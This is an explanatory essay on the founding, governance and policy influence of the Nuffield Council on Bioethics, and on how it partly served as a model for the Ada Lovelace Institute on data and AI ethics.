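# The Nuffield Council on Bioethics as a Model for the Ada Lovelace Institute

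## Why Britain's bioethics council was set up outside government

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is a British advisory body that has examined moral questions in biology and medicine since 1991. The Ada Lovelace Institute, founded in 2018, studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, created both and named the Council as a precedent when it planned the Institute.

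Britain was late to set up a bioethics council, a standing body in which people from several disciplines advise on bioethical questions. The US Congress created a President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine and research in 1978, and François Mitterrand gave France a national ethics committee in 1983. Duncan Wilson's history *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014) describes how people in Britain called for something similar through the 1980s, though they did not all want the same thing.

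Ian Kennedy, an academic lawyer, called for a British counterpart of the President's Commission, on which lawyers and philosophers sat beside doctors and scientists. He had argued in the BBC's 1980 Reith Lectures that doctors were deciding by themselves many questions that were moral rather than technical. The British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body and trade union, had its own plan for a committee with two lay members out of eleven. That would have left professionals with a large majority, which was roughly the situation Kennedy was criticising.

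The philosopher Mary Warnock argued for a standing royal commission. A royal commission is an inquiry whose members the Crown appoints on ministers' advice. Most report once and dissolve, but a standing commission continues and can return to a subject as the science advances. Warnock had seen the drawback of temporary inquiries as chair of the government committee on human fertilisation and embryology, which disbanded after reporting in 1984. The next contentious technique would have needed a new committee.

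Opponents objected that a national committee would slow research and politicise ethics. The first objection is about the committee's powers, since it can slow research only if scientists or ministers have to wait for it. The second is more about who appoints the members, because a minister who chooses them can partly shape the committee's ethical views. A body with no powers and no members appointed by ministers would avoid much of both objections. None of the three proposals made in the 1980s described such a body.

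Margaret Thatcher's government saw no need for any of them. Wilson dates the prime minister's refusal to October 1988, but the exchange in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, took place on 10 November. It also concerned a narrower proposal than a national ethics committee. Sir David Price, a Conservative MP, had asked Thatcher to support a permanent select committee of MPs in the House of Commons on ethical problems in science, technology and medicine. Thatcher answered that the existing departmental committees could already consider such problems and that any change to them was a matter for the House. She did not mention cost, delays to research or an expert commission of the kind Kennedy and Warnock had in mind. Still, her government was unlikely to pay for a new committee when it thought the existing ones were sufficient.

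In 1989 Patrick Nairne advised looking outside government to set up a bioethics council. He had been the most senior civil servant at the Department of Health and Social Security, and had recently chaired a working party on the ethics of HIV and AIDS for the Institute of Medical Ethics. The Nuffield Foundation, established in 1943 by the car manufacturer William Morris, Lord Nuffield, was an obvious place to look because it had its own endowment and didn't need a minister's permission.

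### From the 1990 conference to a working Council

In 1990 the Foundation convened a conference, which found a case for a national ethics committee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *NCoB@25*, an anniversary account by its chair in 2016, lists the reasons. Participants wanted someone to keep the whole field in view, because committees like Warnock's had looked only at separate pieces of it. They wanted more capacity to anticipate issues, or at least to respond quickly. They also wanted to encourage bioethics as a subject in universities, improve co-ordination inside and outside government, and raise public understanding and confidence. There was also a diplomatic reason, because the European Parliament was paying growing attention to recommendations from a specialist committee of the Council of Europe, and Britain had no comparable body to speak for it.

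The founders' hope of examining new techniques before they caused public disquiet did most to shape the council. In vitro fertilisation had recently shown how slowly government could respond. The first child conceived by the technique was born in 1978, but Warnock's committee did not begin work until 1982, and Parliament did not pass a law on the subject until 1990.

The Foundation then consulted more widely, and nearly all respondents were in favour. The Medical Research Council, the state agency that funds medical research, was an exception. Citing experience abroad, it doubted that formal national bodies were much use. The Foundation went ahead without its support and provided three years of funding. The Council began in May 1991 with Nairne as its first chair, David Shapiro as director and a staff of two, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *35 Years Impact Report* (2026).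 Its first report, on genetic screening, came out in December 1993.

By the end of the Nuffield Council's first three years, the Medical Research Council had dropped its reservations. Since 1994 it has shared the cost with the Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a large charity that funds biomedical research. The Medical Research Council is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public agency whose *The Nuffield Council on Bioethics* confirms this arrangement. So although the Nuffield Council stands outside government, it has received some state money for all but its first three years.

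### Who sits on it and how it works

The organisation consists of the Council itself, its staff (the Executive) and a Governing Board. According to a membership pack from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), the Council has around 15 members, with backgrounds ranging across science, medicine, social science, philosophy, law, policy, the media and industry. Members serve for three years and can stay for up to three more. The Council advertises vacancies, a membership committee with an independent chair shortlists and interviews candidates, and the sitting Council makes the final choice. Ministers have no role in this process, but the funders do have a say in who chairs the Council. The Nuffield Foundation's *Professor Dame Sally Macintyre appointed first Chair of the Governing Board* records that they were recruiting the next chair in 2017.

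The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *About us* explains that the Council selects members for their individual qualities and expertise, not as spokespeople for a group or view. Theologians have sat on the Council, for example, but no church has a reserved seat. Members can change their minds more easily in discussion because they have no constituency to answer to. But it also means that the fifteen members, who largely choose their own successors, cannot claim to speak for the public and have to find out what the public thinks by other means.

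The Nuffield Council on Bioethics finds topics through horizon scanning, a continuing search for developments in biomedicine and health that may raise ethical problems later. Its first published scan, in 2020, identified 49 topics. The Council is too small to take on so many, so it applies selection criteria. An earlier list required a topic to arise from recent advances in research or to offer new reasons for reopening an old issue. The topic also had to pose complex ethical questions, and the Council had to be able to add something timely and distinctive. Work on it had to "anticipate or respond to public concern", and there had to be sufficient reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Under the shorter 2026 criteria, the Council considers whether the work would put ethics at the centre of decisions, whether there is good reason to do it now, and whether the Council can do what others cannot.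 Public concern, which was prominent in the founders' thinking, is no longer a separate criterion, though the Council still uses horizon scanning to anticipate issues.

The Council now groups most of its projects under priority areas that last two or three years. The current ones are reproduction and families, the mind and brain, and the environment and health. It also keeps some capacity free for unforeseen issues.

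For each full inquiry, the Council convenes a temporary panel of people from several disciplines, called a working party (in later years a working group). An inquiry usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *What we do*. The panel consults widely and commissions or gathers research, while the Executive, which has about 15 people, does much of the investigation and drafts the text. Council members scrutinise the work at key stages, and the Council as a whole then decides whether to adopt the report. Reports usually end in recommendations to government or other bodies that could act on them. There have been 34 working groups in 35 years.

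The method relies on a mixed group reasoning its way to a shared position, and most such groups have published one. The exception was a working party on research involving animals, which reported in 2005. Its members could not agree on a single ethical view, so they issued a consensus statement of the points they did agree on, the only such statement the Council has published.

Eighteen months is a long time for a body whose founders wanted it to anticipate events or respond to them quickly. Jonathan Montgomery, who chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics from 2012 to 2017, acknowledged in its anniversary account that timeliness was a particular challenge. The Council responded by adding quicker forms of work to its long reports. In about five years it issued sixteen background papers and eleven briefing papers, and sent more than forty responses to parliamentary and other inquiries. From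 the early 2020s it also commissioned public dialogues on pandemics and on genome editing in farmed animals, in which members of the public discussed these issues at length.

### Independent, but not separate

The Council is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation, as is the Institute. According to the Foundation's *Annual report 2025* (2026), the Foundation employs the staff of both, and its trustees keep overall responsibility for everything the Foundation does. The boards that oversee the two bodies have no formal fiduciary duties, so the legal obligations of running the charity rest with the trustees. The report calls such bodies "semi-autonomous".

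The Nuffield Foundation's job description *Chair of the Governing Board* (2024) gives the most exact account of what the Council's independence means in practice. The Council decides independently how to carry out its work on the topics it has chosen, and what to conclude and recommend. It is accountable to its funders for delivering the strategy they fund and for keeping its topics within an agreed remit. The funders provide money in five-year blocks, and the current one runs from 2024 to 2028.

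The Governing Board oversees that arrangement. The three funders set it up in 2017, and as described in 2024 it has one officer from each funder and three independent members, one of whom is the chair. The chair may not sit on the Council. The Board normally meets twice a year, endorses the budget and work plans, and considers reputational risks. The Council identifies and ranks topics, but the Board "oversees topic selections", according to the Nuffield Foundation's *New Chair and Members announced for the Governing Board*. The Council therefore has more freedom in reaching its conclusions than in choosing its topics.

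This matters because two of the three funders have a stake in the subject. The Medical Research Council and Wellcome pay for research on technologies that the Council may be asked to judge. *Public bioethics and the virtues of national ethics* warns that, without independence, critics could accuse the Council of giving false assurance that scientific advances are ethical. The Nuffield Foundation has little to gain from a favourable verdict on a new treatment, because it mainly funds research on education, welfare and justice, and its money comes from investments worth £596 million at the end of 2025. But the arrangement still relies on the other two funders tolerating conclusions they dislike.

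### Authority in place of powers

The Council's recommendations are not binding. It cannot license a clinic or stop an experiment, and no law obliges ministers to reply to its reports. The people at the 1990 conference understood this and expected its authority to rest on four things: the standing and quality of its chair and members, the value and public impact of its work, its independence, and its ability to turn the wide agreement that such a body was needed into influence. The Council would have to earn the first two again with each appointment and each report. The last would weaken over the decades as the goodwill that greets a new institution faded.

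Montgomery later argued that a council without an official position had to earn respect through its virtues. Three seemed crucial: independence, the courage to say unpopular things, and a habit of talking with policymakers instead of only commenting from outside. Talking with policymakers can weaken independence, because advisers who spend years in conversation with officials learn what officials will accept and may start to adjust their advice to fit.

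At the Council's 25th anniversary meeting, Chris Whitty, then chief scientific adviser at the Department of Health, argued that the Council owed its influence to its lack of formal power. Lobbyists had little interest in a body without such power, he said, so others could trust it. The argument has some force, and Whitty was among those the Council advised. But it is weaker than it seems, because lobbyists care about influence whether or not it is formal, and a council whose reports reliably influenced ministers would be well worth lobbying.

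Unlike Britain, most countries with a bioethics council have made it an official body. The president of the Bundestag appoints the members of the German Ethics Council, half of them proposed by parliament and half by the federal government. In France the president of the republic names the head of the national ethics committee. State appointment gives a council official standing and makes its advice awkward for politicians to ignore. It also ties the council to politics, as opponents of a British committee had feared. American commissions have tended to be replaced when the president changes. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama disbanded George W. Bush's council and appointed a different one.

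Britain's arrangement has left a gap that a state body might have filled. Montgomery observed in 2016 that official ethical advice in the UK was still scattered among regulators, expert groups and parliamentary committees, and that no one had formal authority to co-ordinate it. Abroad, however, the Council acts much like a national committee. It has represented the UK at the global summit of such committees, and its staff have taken part in the Council of Europe's work on bioethics at the government's invitation. A change of government does not threaten the Council's existence as it can threaten an American commission's, but the Council does depend on three funders, who decide every five years whether to renew its grant.

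## What the Council has achieved since 1991

People who know the Council well disagree about whether independence from government has helped or weakened it. Wilson concludes in *The Making of British Bioethics* that independence left the Council's advice with little influence in the early years. Whitty argued almost the reverse at an anniversary meeting in 2016, attributing the Council's influence to its lack of power. Other speakers at the meeting warned that national bioethics bodies could end up "worthy but irrelevant", although the Council recalls being reassured that it had avoided this.

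Wilson and Whitty disagree partly because Wilson was describing a new body and Whitty one that had built its reputation over 25 years. They also differ over what influence means. Whitty was explaining why officials might trust the Council's reports, but a minister can trust a report and still not act on it. Settling the disagreement requires looking at what happened to the Council's recommendations.

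In its 2026 impact report, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics counts 80 reports and other publications, 218 mentions in Parliament (about six a year), and 11,150 media mentions since 2012. These figures measure activity and attention. An MP who mentions a report may be rejecting it or using it to support a position they already held. In one debate on genome editing in farmed animals, MPs on both sides of the Commons cited the same Council report. The Council also doesn't say how many recommendations it has made or what share were adopted, so readers can't calculate a success rate from these totals.

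The impact report's accounts of eight projects are more informative, but the Council chose the projects, and six of the eight people whose endorsements accompany the accounts chaired or sat on the relevant working group. The Council has also overstated a result at least once. Its *Impact Report 2018–2023* listed a licensing scheme for Botox and similar procedures as introduced in February 2022, whereas the 2026 report described a 2022 Act that "paved the way" for a scheme.

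### Mitochondrial donation

The best-documented example of the Council's influence is mitochondrial donation, a form of in vitro fertilisation. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, embryologists take the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg or from an embryo made with it. They put it into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and no nuclear DNA. The child then has nuclear DNA from two parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, so the technique raised a harder ethical question than most fertility treatments.

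Much was in place before the Council took up the subject. A team at Newcastle University was developing the technique, and families with mitochondrial disease wanted it. UK law did not let clinics implant an egg or embryo with altered DNA, but in 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to make an exception for this disease through regulations, which need a vote in both Houses but not a new Act. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) already licensed fertility clinics and could supervise a new treatment.

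In its June 2012 report, the Council concluded that the treatment would be ethically acceptable for affected families if further research showed that it was safe and effective. Clinics would have to offer it with information and counselling from trained specialists, and with long-term follow-up of the children. The Council also challenged the phrase "three-parent baby", then common in the press, arguing that a mitochondrial donor is neither a biological nor a legal parent.

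After the report, the HFEA convened scientific panels to review the evidence on safety and ran a nationwide public dialogue, which found support for bringing the technique into clinics. The government drafted regulations, and the Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, followed by the Lords. The Council briefed politicians throughout the months before the vote, and the House of Commons Library cited the Council's report in its research briefing for MPs. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic to offer the treatment in 2017, and news came in 2025 that eight healthy children had been born through the service.

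Douglas Turnbull, the clinical lead for the health service's specialist service for rare mitochondrial diseases, calls the Council's report "key to the change" in the law. Turnbull saw the process closely, but he was also one of the scientists who most wanted the change. The evidence on safety came from researchers and the HFEA's panels, and the political pressure came largely from scientists and patients. The Council added a detailed ethical argument, from people who would neither provide the treatment nor receive it, almost three years before the vote. MPs could cite it when opponents claimed that Parliament was rushing. That probably made the regulations easier to pass, but they passed by a majority of 254, so it's hard to know whether they would have failed without the report. The Council was also not completely separate from the science, because Wellcome, one of its three funders, was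 also funding the Newcastle research.

The existing law and regulator did a lot to turn the advice into practice. Counselling and follow-up were realistic conditions because the HFEA could attach them to a licence. The Council has made slower progress where no regulator has clear authority. In 2024 it reported on stem cell-based embryo models, laboratory-grown structures that mimic early embryos and fall outside the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. It recommended amending the Act to distinguish the models from embryos, ban implanting the models for reproduction, and let regulators test flexible forms of oversight. In a 2026 briefing it was still urging the government to amend the Act.

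Neural organoids, small models of brain tissue grown from human stem cells, present a similar problem. The Council found in 2026 that responsibility for them was spread across several bodies, none of which could deal with all the issues alone. It recommended that those bodies write guidance together, and in October it began convening them itself, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* explains. The members include regulators and research organisations, so their guidance on best practice may well shape what researchers do, but it will not be law.

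### Public health, police databases and private clinics

The Council's most widely used idea is probably the "intervention ladder" from its 2007 report on public health. The ladder ranks government health measures by how far they intrude on people's choices, and more intrusive measures need stronger justification. On the bottom rung, the government does nothing or only monitors. Above that, it can inform people, make healthier choices possible, change the default option, offer incentives, impose disincentives such as taxes, restrict choice, and finally remove choice, as in compulsory quarantine.

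In 2010 the coalition government drew on the ladder in its white paper on public health. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, named the Council when telling Parliament that ministers would try "voluntary and less intrusive approaches" first and regulate only where those failed. Ministers rarely credit an outside body's framework so openly. But the ladder doesn't require a government to try the least intrusive measures first. If information campaigns have already failed, a tax may be justified straight away. The Council had also paired the ladder with a "stewardship model", which gives the state a reason to act because it has a duty to make healthy lives more achievable. Ministers could therefore use the Council's framework while doing less than the Council wanted. In *A Balanced Intervention Ladder* (2015), the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Caroline West criticised the ladder itself for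 implying that public health measures can only reduce people's autonomy, when some of them increase it.

The 2007 report also made recommendations on obesity. In 2020 the government announced calorie labels on menus and restrictions on advertising unhealthy food to children, which the Council presents as in line with its recommendations. Four prime ministers had held office in that time, and many health organisations had asked for the same measures. Boris Johnson announced the strategy a few months after being in intensive care with Covid-19, which is a more immediate explanation than the 2007 report. The Council may have been right early without having caused the policy.

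Another report from 2007, on the forensic use of DNA and fingerprints, had its clearest effect through a court. At the time, the police in England and Wales could indefinitely keep the DNA profile of almost anyone they had arrested, even after an acquittal. The Council recommended that they generally keep profiles permanently only after a conviction. In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* that the British policy violated the right to respect for private life. The judges summarised the Council's report and noted in their reasoning its concerns about young people and the over-representation of ethnic minorities in the database. The two applicants had begun their case well before 2007, so the report strengthened an existing challenge. The Council had no power over the police, but its analysis reached a court with power over the British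 government. Parliament changed the rules in 2012.

Regulators and professional bodies have sometimes acted without any new law. In 2017 the Council reported on non-invasive prenatal testing, which checks a pregnant woman's blood for signs of genetic conditions in the fetus. The health service was preparing to offer the test, and private clinics were already selling it with little scrutiny. Over the next few years the Care Quality Commission began inspecting private clinics, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists issued guidance, and the Advertising Standards Authority banned misleading online advertisements from three large providers. The largest private provider stopped testing for sex chromosome conditions after the Council questioned the test's accuracy. This last change is good evidence of the Council's influence, because the Council had raised that specific objection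 with the company.

Other advice had less effect. In 2011 the Council recommended that the health service consider paying the funeral expenses of organ donors. The proposal made headlines, but the health service never adopted it. England moved to an opt-out system instead, and the Council then advised on how to support bereaved families under it. The 2005 consensus statement on animal research gave ministers a list of shared points, though they might have wanted a verdict.

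The Council's first commission from government complicates Wilson's explanation for its early weakness. In December 2022 the health secretary asked the Council to review disagreements between parents and doctors over the care of critically ill children. It reported in September 2023. By the end of that year, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, it was still trying to persuade the government to set up a taskforce to carry out the recommendations, even though a minister had asked for the advice.

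### The assisted dying jury

In 2024 the Council tried a different way of informing Parliament by commissioning England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying. Members of the public heard evidence and deliberated over eight weeks from April to June, and 20 of the 28 jurors who voted at the end supported changing the law to permit assisted dying. The Council published interim findings in September. In time for the Commons debate on 29 November, it also released *Policy briefing on Citizens' Jury* (2024), an analysis of the jurors' reasons by Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the jury. The final report (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) combined the jury's findings with two nationally representative surveys.

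Parliamentarians used the work. The Conservative peer David Willetts told the Lords he had been "very influenced" by it, and Liam McArthur, who introduced the Scottish bill, drew on it. The Council points out that the bill for England and Wales matches several of the jury's recommendations, such as restricting eligibility to terminally ill people with mental capacity. This is weaker evidence of influence, because earlier assisted dying bills had contained the same restrictions.

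Right To Life UK, which campaigns against assisted dying, objected that the Council had asked jurors whether the law should permit it rather than whether they supported the current law. It also cited a 2021 poll in which 42% of the public thought "assisted dying" meant letting dying people stop life-prolonging treatment. That confusion is a much bigger problem for surveys than for jurors who had spent eight weeks on the subject. The objection about framing applies to both, and it matters more for the Council than for a polling company because the Council's only authority with legislators on either side comes from being seen as fair.

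### Heritable genome editing

The Council's most disputed report came out in July 2018. It considered whether parents might one day edit an embryo's genome to influence the characteristics that their child and the child's descendants would inherit. UK law prohibited this. The working party, chaired by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, concluded that such editing could be morally permissible if it was intended to secure the future person's welfare and was consistent with it, and if it did not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. The working party recommended that, if Parliament ever allowed such editing, regulators should license each case separately and only within a clinical study, with long-term monitoring of individuals and groups.

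Readers interpreted this conclusion very differently. Williams, in *Bioethics Council*, emphasised that the Council had not recommended an immediate change in the law. BioEdge's *UK bioethics thinktank endorses germline modification* called the conclusion a "green light" and quoted Yeung's view that there was no reason to rule editing out in principle. Both readings are accurate, because the Council had rejected the view that such editing is wrong whatever its purpose but had not asked Parliament to permit it.

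Much of the dispute is about the first principle, which does not restrict editing to preventing disease. The US National Academies had said in 2017 that any trials should be limited to preventing serious conditions. Yeung expected the first uses to fall within that limit, but accepted that parents might later pursue "a wider range of goals". Critics of heritable editing fear that without such a limit it would spread to enhancement. The Council's approach has the advantage of directly addressing what matters, the effects on the child and on other people. But a limit to serious disease is easier to enforce, because a regulator can judge a diagnosis much more easily than welfare or social division.

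Four months after the report, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Donna Dickenson, a bioethicist, and Marcy Darnovsky, who runs an American group critical of heritable editing, asked in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2019 whether a permissive scientific culture had encouraged the experiment, and counted the Council's report among the signs of that culture. The report cannot have prompted the experiment, because the pregnancy began before the report came out. The experiment would also have failed the Council's tests, since He worked largely in secret and was trying to protect the twins from HIV, which they could have avoided without editing. Dickenson and Darnovsky's broader charge is harder to answer, because each time a respected body accepts heritable editing in principle, debate is more likely to be about the conditions for allowing it,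 which leaves less room for people who object to the practice itself.

Sociologists have made this argument about bioethics in general. John Evans's *Playing God?* (2002) found that as professional bioethicists replaced theologians in American debates on human genetic engineering, discussion shifted from which ends were worth pursuing to whether the means were acceptable. The Council's record partly fits this pattern. It gave conditional approval to mitochondrial donation, genome editing and embryo models, and it has defended legal limits on embryo models partly as a way to maintain public confidence and avoid a backlash that could halt research. But it has also called for restrictions on police databases, private prenatal testing and cosmetic procedures for under-18s, and in 1996 it recommended that no one transplant animal organs into people until a national committee had approved the trials.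 The Council does sometimes restrain new science, though in these cases it restrained the police and private businesses more readily than researchers.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The Council's current review of embryo research raises the same issue. British researchers may keep a human embryo in the laboratory only until 14 days after fertilisation or until the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's layout, appears, whichever comes first. For decades the limit barely restricted their work because no one could keep an embryo alive that long. Two publications in 2016 suggested this would soon change. The Council held a workshop on whether to revisit the limit and published the participants' differing opinions, as the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* describes.

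In 2024 the regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Council began a major review the following year with a grant from Wellcome, which, it notes, has long supported research on human development. The Council says it will set out the options and their implications without advocating one. Its project description, *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, is a little less neutral, since it says the aim is to inform "legislative reform". The Council's director, Danielle Hamm, has also warned that the UK risks "falling behind" in fertility research if the law does not keep up, as reported in BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. This does not determine what the review will conclude, but opponents of a longer limit have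 some reason to ask whether the Council started from a neutral position.

The public dialogue gives them some protection. More than 100 people, broadly representative of the UK population, took part in a Citizens' Summit, and the organisers held separate conversations with groups that medical research often leaves out. Participants used nine fictional encounters to consider three possible approaches to the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* reproduces these encounters as recordings, including one in which a father and daughter discuss embryo research and their Christian faith.

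An oversight group of academics, clinicians and engagement specialists has overseen the dialogue. The minutes of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) show that members asked for the draft report to include people who favoured a lower limit or no limit, and to explain what had led any participants to change their minds. Independent evaluators are also assessing how well the dialogue worked, but not whether the Council influences policy.

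The Council planned to publish the dialogue findings and its own report together in autumn 2026, but neither appears to have come out by 5 December. Only Parliament can change the limit, and the government has set no clear timetable for doing so.

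## How the Council became a pattern for an AI body, 2016 to 2018

The campaign for a British council on data ethics started from an American example. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told MPs that the United States had a council on the ethics of big data and wondered whether the UK needed "something similar". The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, had helped set up the American council. In November 2015 the Society brought together 28 people from government, universities and business to discuss what a British one might do.

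The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016) took up the idea and recommended that the government set up a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The MPs wanted help weighing privacy against the benefits of using data. New EU law seemed to let organisations re-use old personal data, and perhaps identify people in anonymised records, if they could cite a "legitimate interest" or the "public interest".

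Ministers agreed in April 2016, promising in a response published by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee to consider how to set up a "Council for Data Science Ethics". That October the committee asked for a standing commission on AI. This time the government pointed to studies under way at the Royal Society (the national academy of science) and the British Academy (its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences).

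The two academies reported in June 2017. The British Academy's *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017) explains that the academies wanted an independent body to oversee, or "steward", the whole system of rules and organisations that govern data. It would monitor how people used data, set standards and propose solutions where interests conflicted. This was a bigger job than the Nuffield Council had ever had. For a precedent in bioethics, the British Academy chose Warnock's committee and the HFEA, a regulator with legal powers.

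On the same day, the Nuffield Foundation announced that it was planning a Convention on Data Ethics with the academies, the Royal Statistical Society and the Turing Institute. The Convention would be a "deliberative body" where academics, policymakers and businesses could discuss the uses of data. The announcement did not mention the Council.

### techUK's proposal and the Council's reply

The comparison with the Council came from industry. At a fringe event during the Conservative Party conference in October 2017, Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade association techUK, suggested a similar institution for data and AI. According to techUK, he wanted a forum for public debate that would also give companies, academics and policymakers impartial expert advice. Walker had sat on the academies' working group, so he knew about their proposal for a stewardship body.

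The Nuffield Council on Bioethics replied that the suggestion was flattering and took it as a sign that industry would welcome independent advice and, presumably, governance. A trade association may also prefer a body that advises its members to one that can fine them, though Walker later said that digital ethics was no substitute for regulation. The Council did not offer to do the job itself. Its remit covered only developments related to biology, which excluded most uses of data and AI.

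The Council also commented on an alternative, a research unit on ethics and society that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had just set up. Outside fellows were to criticise and guide the unit's work. The Council expected the unit to produce useful knowledge, but thought that a unit inside the company could not have the independence needed to build public confidence. It predicted that the academies and their partners, including the Foundation, were more likely to create the advisory body that techUK wanted. By then the Foundation, which was one of the Council's funders, had already announced the Convention.

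Soon afterwards, the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, which summarises a seminar held on 16 October 2017, noted that the Convention "could be modelled on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics". The academies added that the summary did not represent their views or those of anyone who attended. Shah's paper for the same seminar was more specific. He wanted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, to take on the regulatory work, while the Convention handled the "more reflective functions". The two could then support each other as the HFEA and the Council did.

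Some of the resemblance came through people who had worked within the Council. Ottoline Leyser, the plant biologist who co-chaired the academies' report, is listed as deputy chair in the Council's 2015 publication *The collection, linking and use of data in biomedical research*.

The government complicated the plan on 22 November by announcing its own advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) presented the Convention as a complement to the CDEI that would work "upstream of government and regulation". Leyser (2017) suggested a different division of work in a letter to the chair of the Lords science committee. She thought the Convention could take the long view while the CDEI dealt with more immediate problems and advised on legislation.

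### Gardam's plan for the Convention

Tim Gardam (2017), the Foundation's chief executive, gave the fullest account of the plan in *Social well-being and data ethics*, a speech at a techUK conference that December. He divided the work into three spheres. The ICO would regulate, the CDEI would advise government, regulators and industry, and the Convention would give people with different interests somewhere to "stand back and engage with one another". He argued that the ICO and the CDEI, as arms of government, should not be the only bodies doing this work.

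The Convention would consider uses of data and AI that were "not unlawful" but might have large effects, such as causing widespread harm or good, or unsettling ideas like consent and ownership. It would judge them by whether they promoted human flourishing, a principle taken from the academies' report. Gardam had heard that government lawyers found the term hard to put into legislation, and thought this was a good reason for the Convention to keep it. He also wanted the Convention to consider the harm of holding back useful technology, and to have a "bias towards impact" even if that sometimes led to failure.

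Gardam said that "some of our thinking derives from" the decision to establish the Council, and quoted its founders' hope of anticipating new techniques. He did not claim to be copying the Council, but the structure he described was very close to it. The table compares both structures with that of the Institute the Foundation actually set up.

| | Council | Planned Convention, 2017 | Institute, 2018 |
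|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 15, sitting as individuals | 12 to 15, sitting as individuals | Initial advisory board of nine, drawn from the Foundation and its partners |
| Leadership | A chair, with a separate director of staff | A chair "with authority in the field" | An executive chair |
| Staff | About 15 | About 10 | Size not stated at launch |
| Main work | Inquiries by working parties | Working parties led by members | Research projects, events and fellowships, with some working groups |
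| Funding | The Foundation, Wellcome and the Medical Research Council | Led by the Foundation, with other funders possible | £5 million from the Foundation over five years |
| Formal powers | None | None | None |

### What changed before the launch

The Foundation announced the Institute on 27 March 2018 (techUK, 2018). The founding partners were the Turing Institute, the two academies, the Royal Statistical Society, Wellcome, techUK, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network and the Council. In the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS helps launch Ada Lovelace Institute for data ethics*, Shah welcomed the Institute as the kind of body the Society had "long been calling for".

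Like the Council, the Institute was independent of government, had no powers and brought together people from different disciplines. It also planned to use horizon scanning. Its funding followed the earlier pattern too, as the Foundation had been the Council's only funder for the first three years.

The largest change was that the Institute became a research organisation. When the Nuffield Foundation announced the Institute, the first of its three aims was to bring people together to build a shared understanding of ethical questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, a prospectus published later in 2018, put building evidence first and described an "independent research and deliberative body". The Institute would study particular uses of AI in areas such as housing, work, health and education, and ask which groups gained and which lost. It would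 keep working groups, but only to examine ethical "test cases" alongside the research.

The founders dropped the standing panel of 12 to 15 individuals that would have chosen the Convention's priorities and led its working parties. Instead, the Institute had an executive chair, Alan Wilson, who was running the Turing Institute when the Foundation announced the launch. Its first advisory board included Shah, Walker, Julie Maxton of the Royal Society and Pete Mills, the Council's assistant director. Unlike the Council's members, the board's members came from the organisations that had helped to found the Institute. But the Institute barely existed yet, so the board is weak evidence of how the founders meant to govern it permanently.

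Neither the launch announcement nor the prospectus gave a reason for dropping the panel, but Gardam's speech suggests one. He had complained of a lack of objective evidence about how data use affected different parts of society, and said, "You can't decide whether an action is ethical, without understanding the implications." The Council could usually draw on a large body of medical research before it deliberated, but a panel on data ethics would have had much less to work with.

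It is therefore fair to say that the Convention, as Gardam presented it, was modelled on the Council, but "modelled on" is too strong for the Institute. The Foundation cited the Council in both the announcement and the prospectus as evidence of its own record in the ethics of science, but did not say that the Institute would work in the same way. This affects how far we can judge the Institute's prospects by the Council's achievements, because the Council's reports carry the authority of a panel that has agreed on an answer, while the Institute would depend more on the quality of its evidence.

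### Independence and trust

Even a loose adaptation of the Council's method, which was developed for biology, required some reason to think it would suit AI. Gardam argued, roughly, that people trust a body independent of government and commercial interests, so researchers and companies will discuss new technology there early. The body can then anticipate problems, and its advice can shape rules and professional practice even though it has no formal powers. The argument depends on the body winning people's trust.

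The Council's criticism of DeepMind's unit supports the case for an independent body, since few people would accept a company's own verdict on its products. But the Council was designed mainly to be independent of ministers, and for a body on AI, companies were at least as large a concern. Gardam said that the technology sector arguably had more direct influence over individual decisions than states did. Because of the Foundation's endowment, the Institute did not have to ask companies for money, and it promised to be open about its funding and relationships. Still, techUK, whose members made many of the products that the Institute would study, was a founding partner and had a seat on the first board.

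Keeping companies at a distance also makes it harder to learn what they are doing. Gardam credited the Council with persuading leading scientists to "open up their thinking", which is easier in a field where researchers expect to publish their methods. A technology company may treat its data and algorithms as trade secrets, and an outside body without powers can't demand them. DeepMind's unit was less independent than the proposed Convention but better placed to find out what DeepMind was doing.

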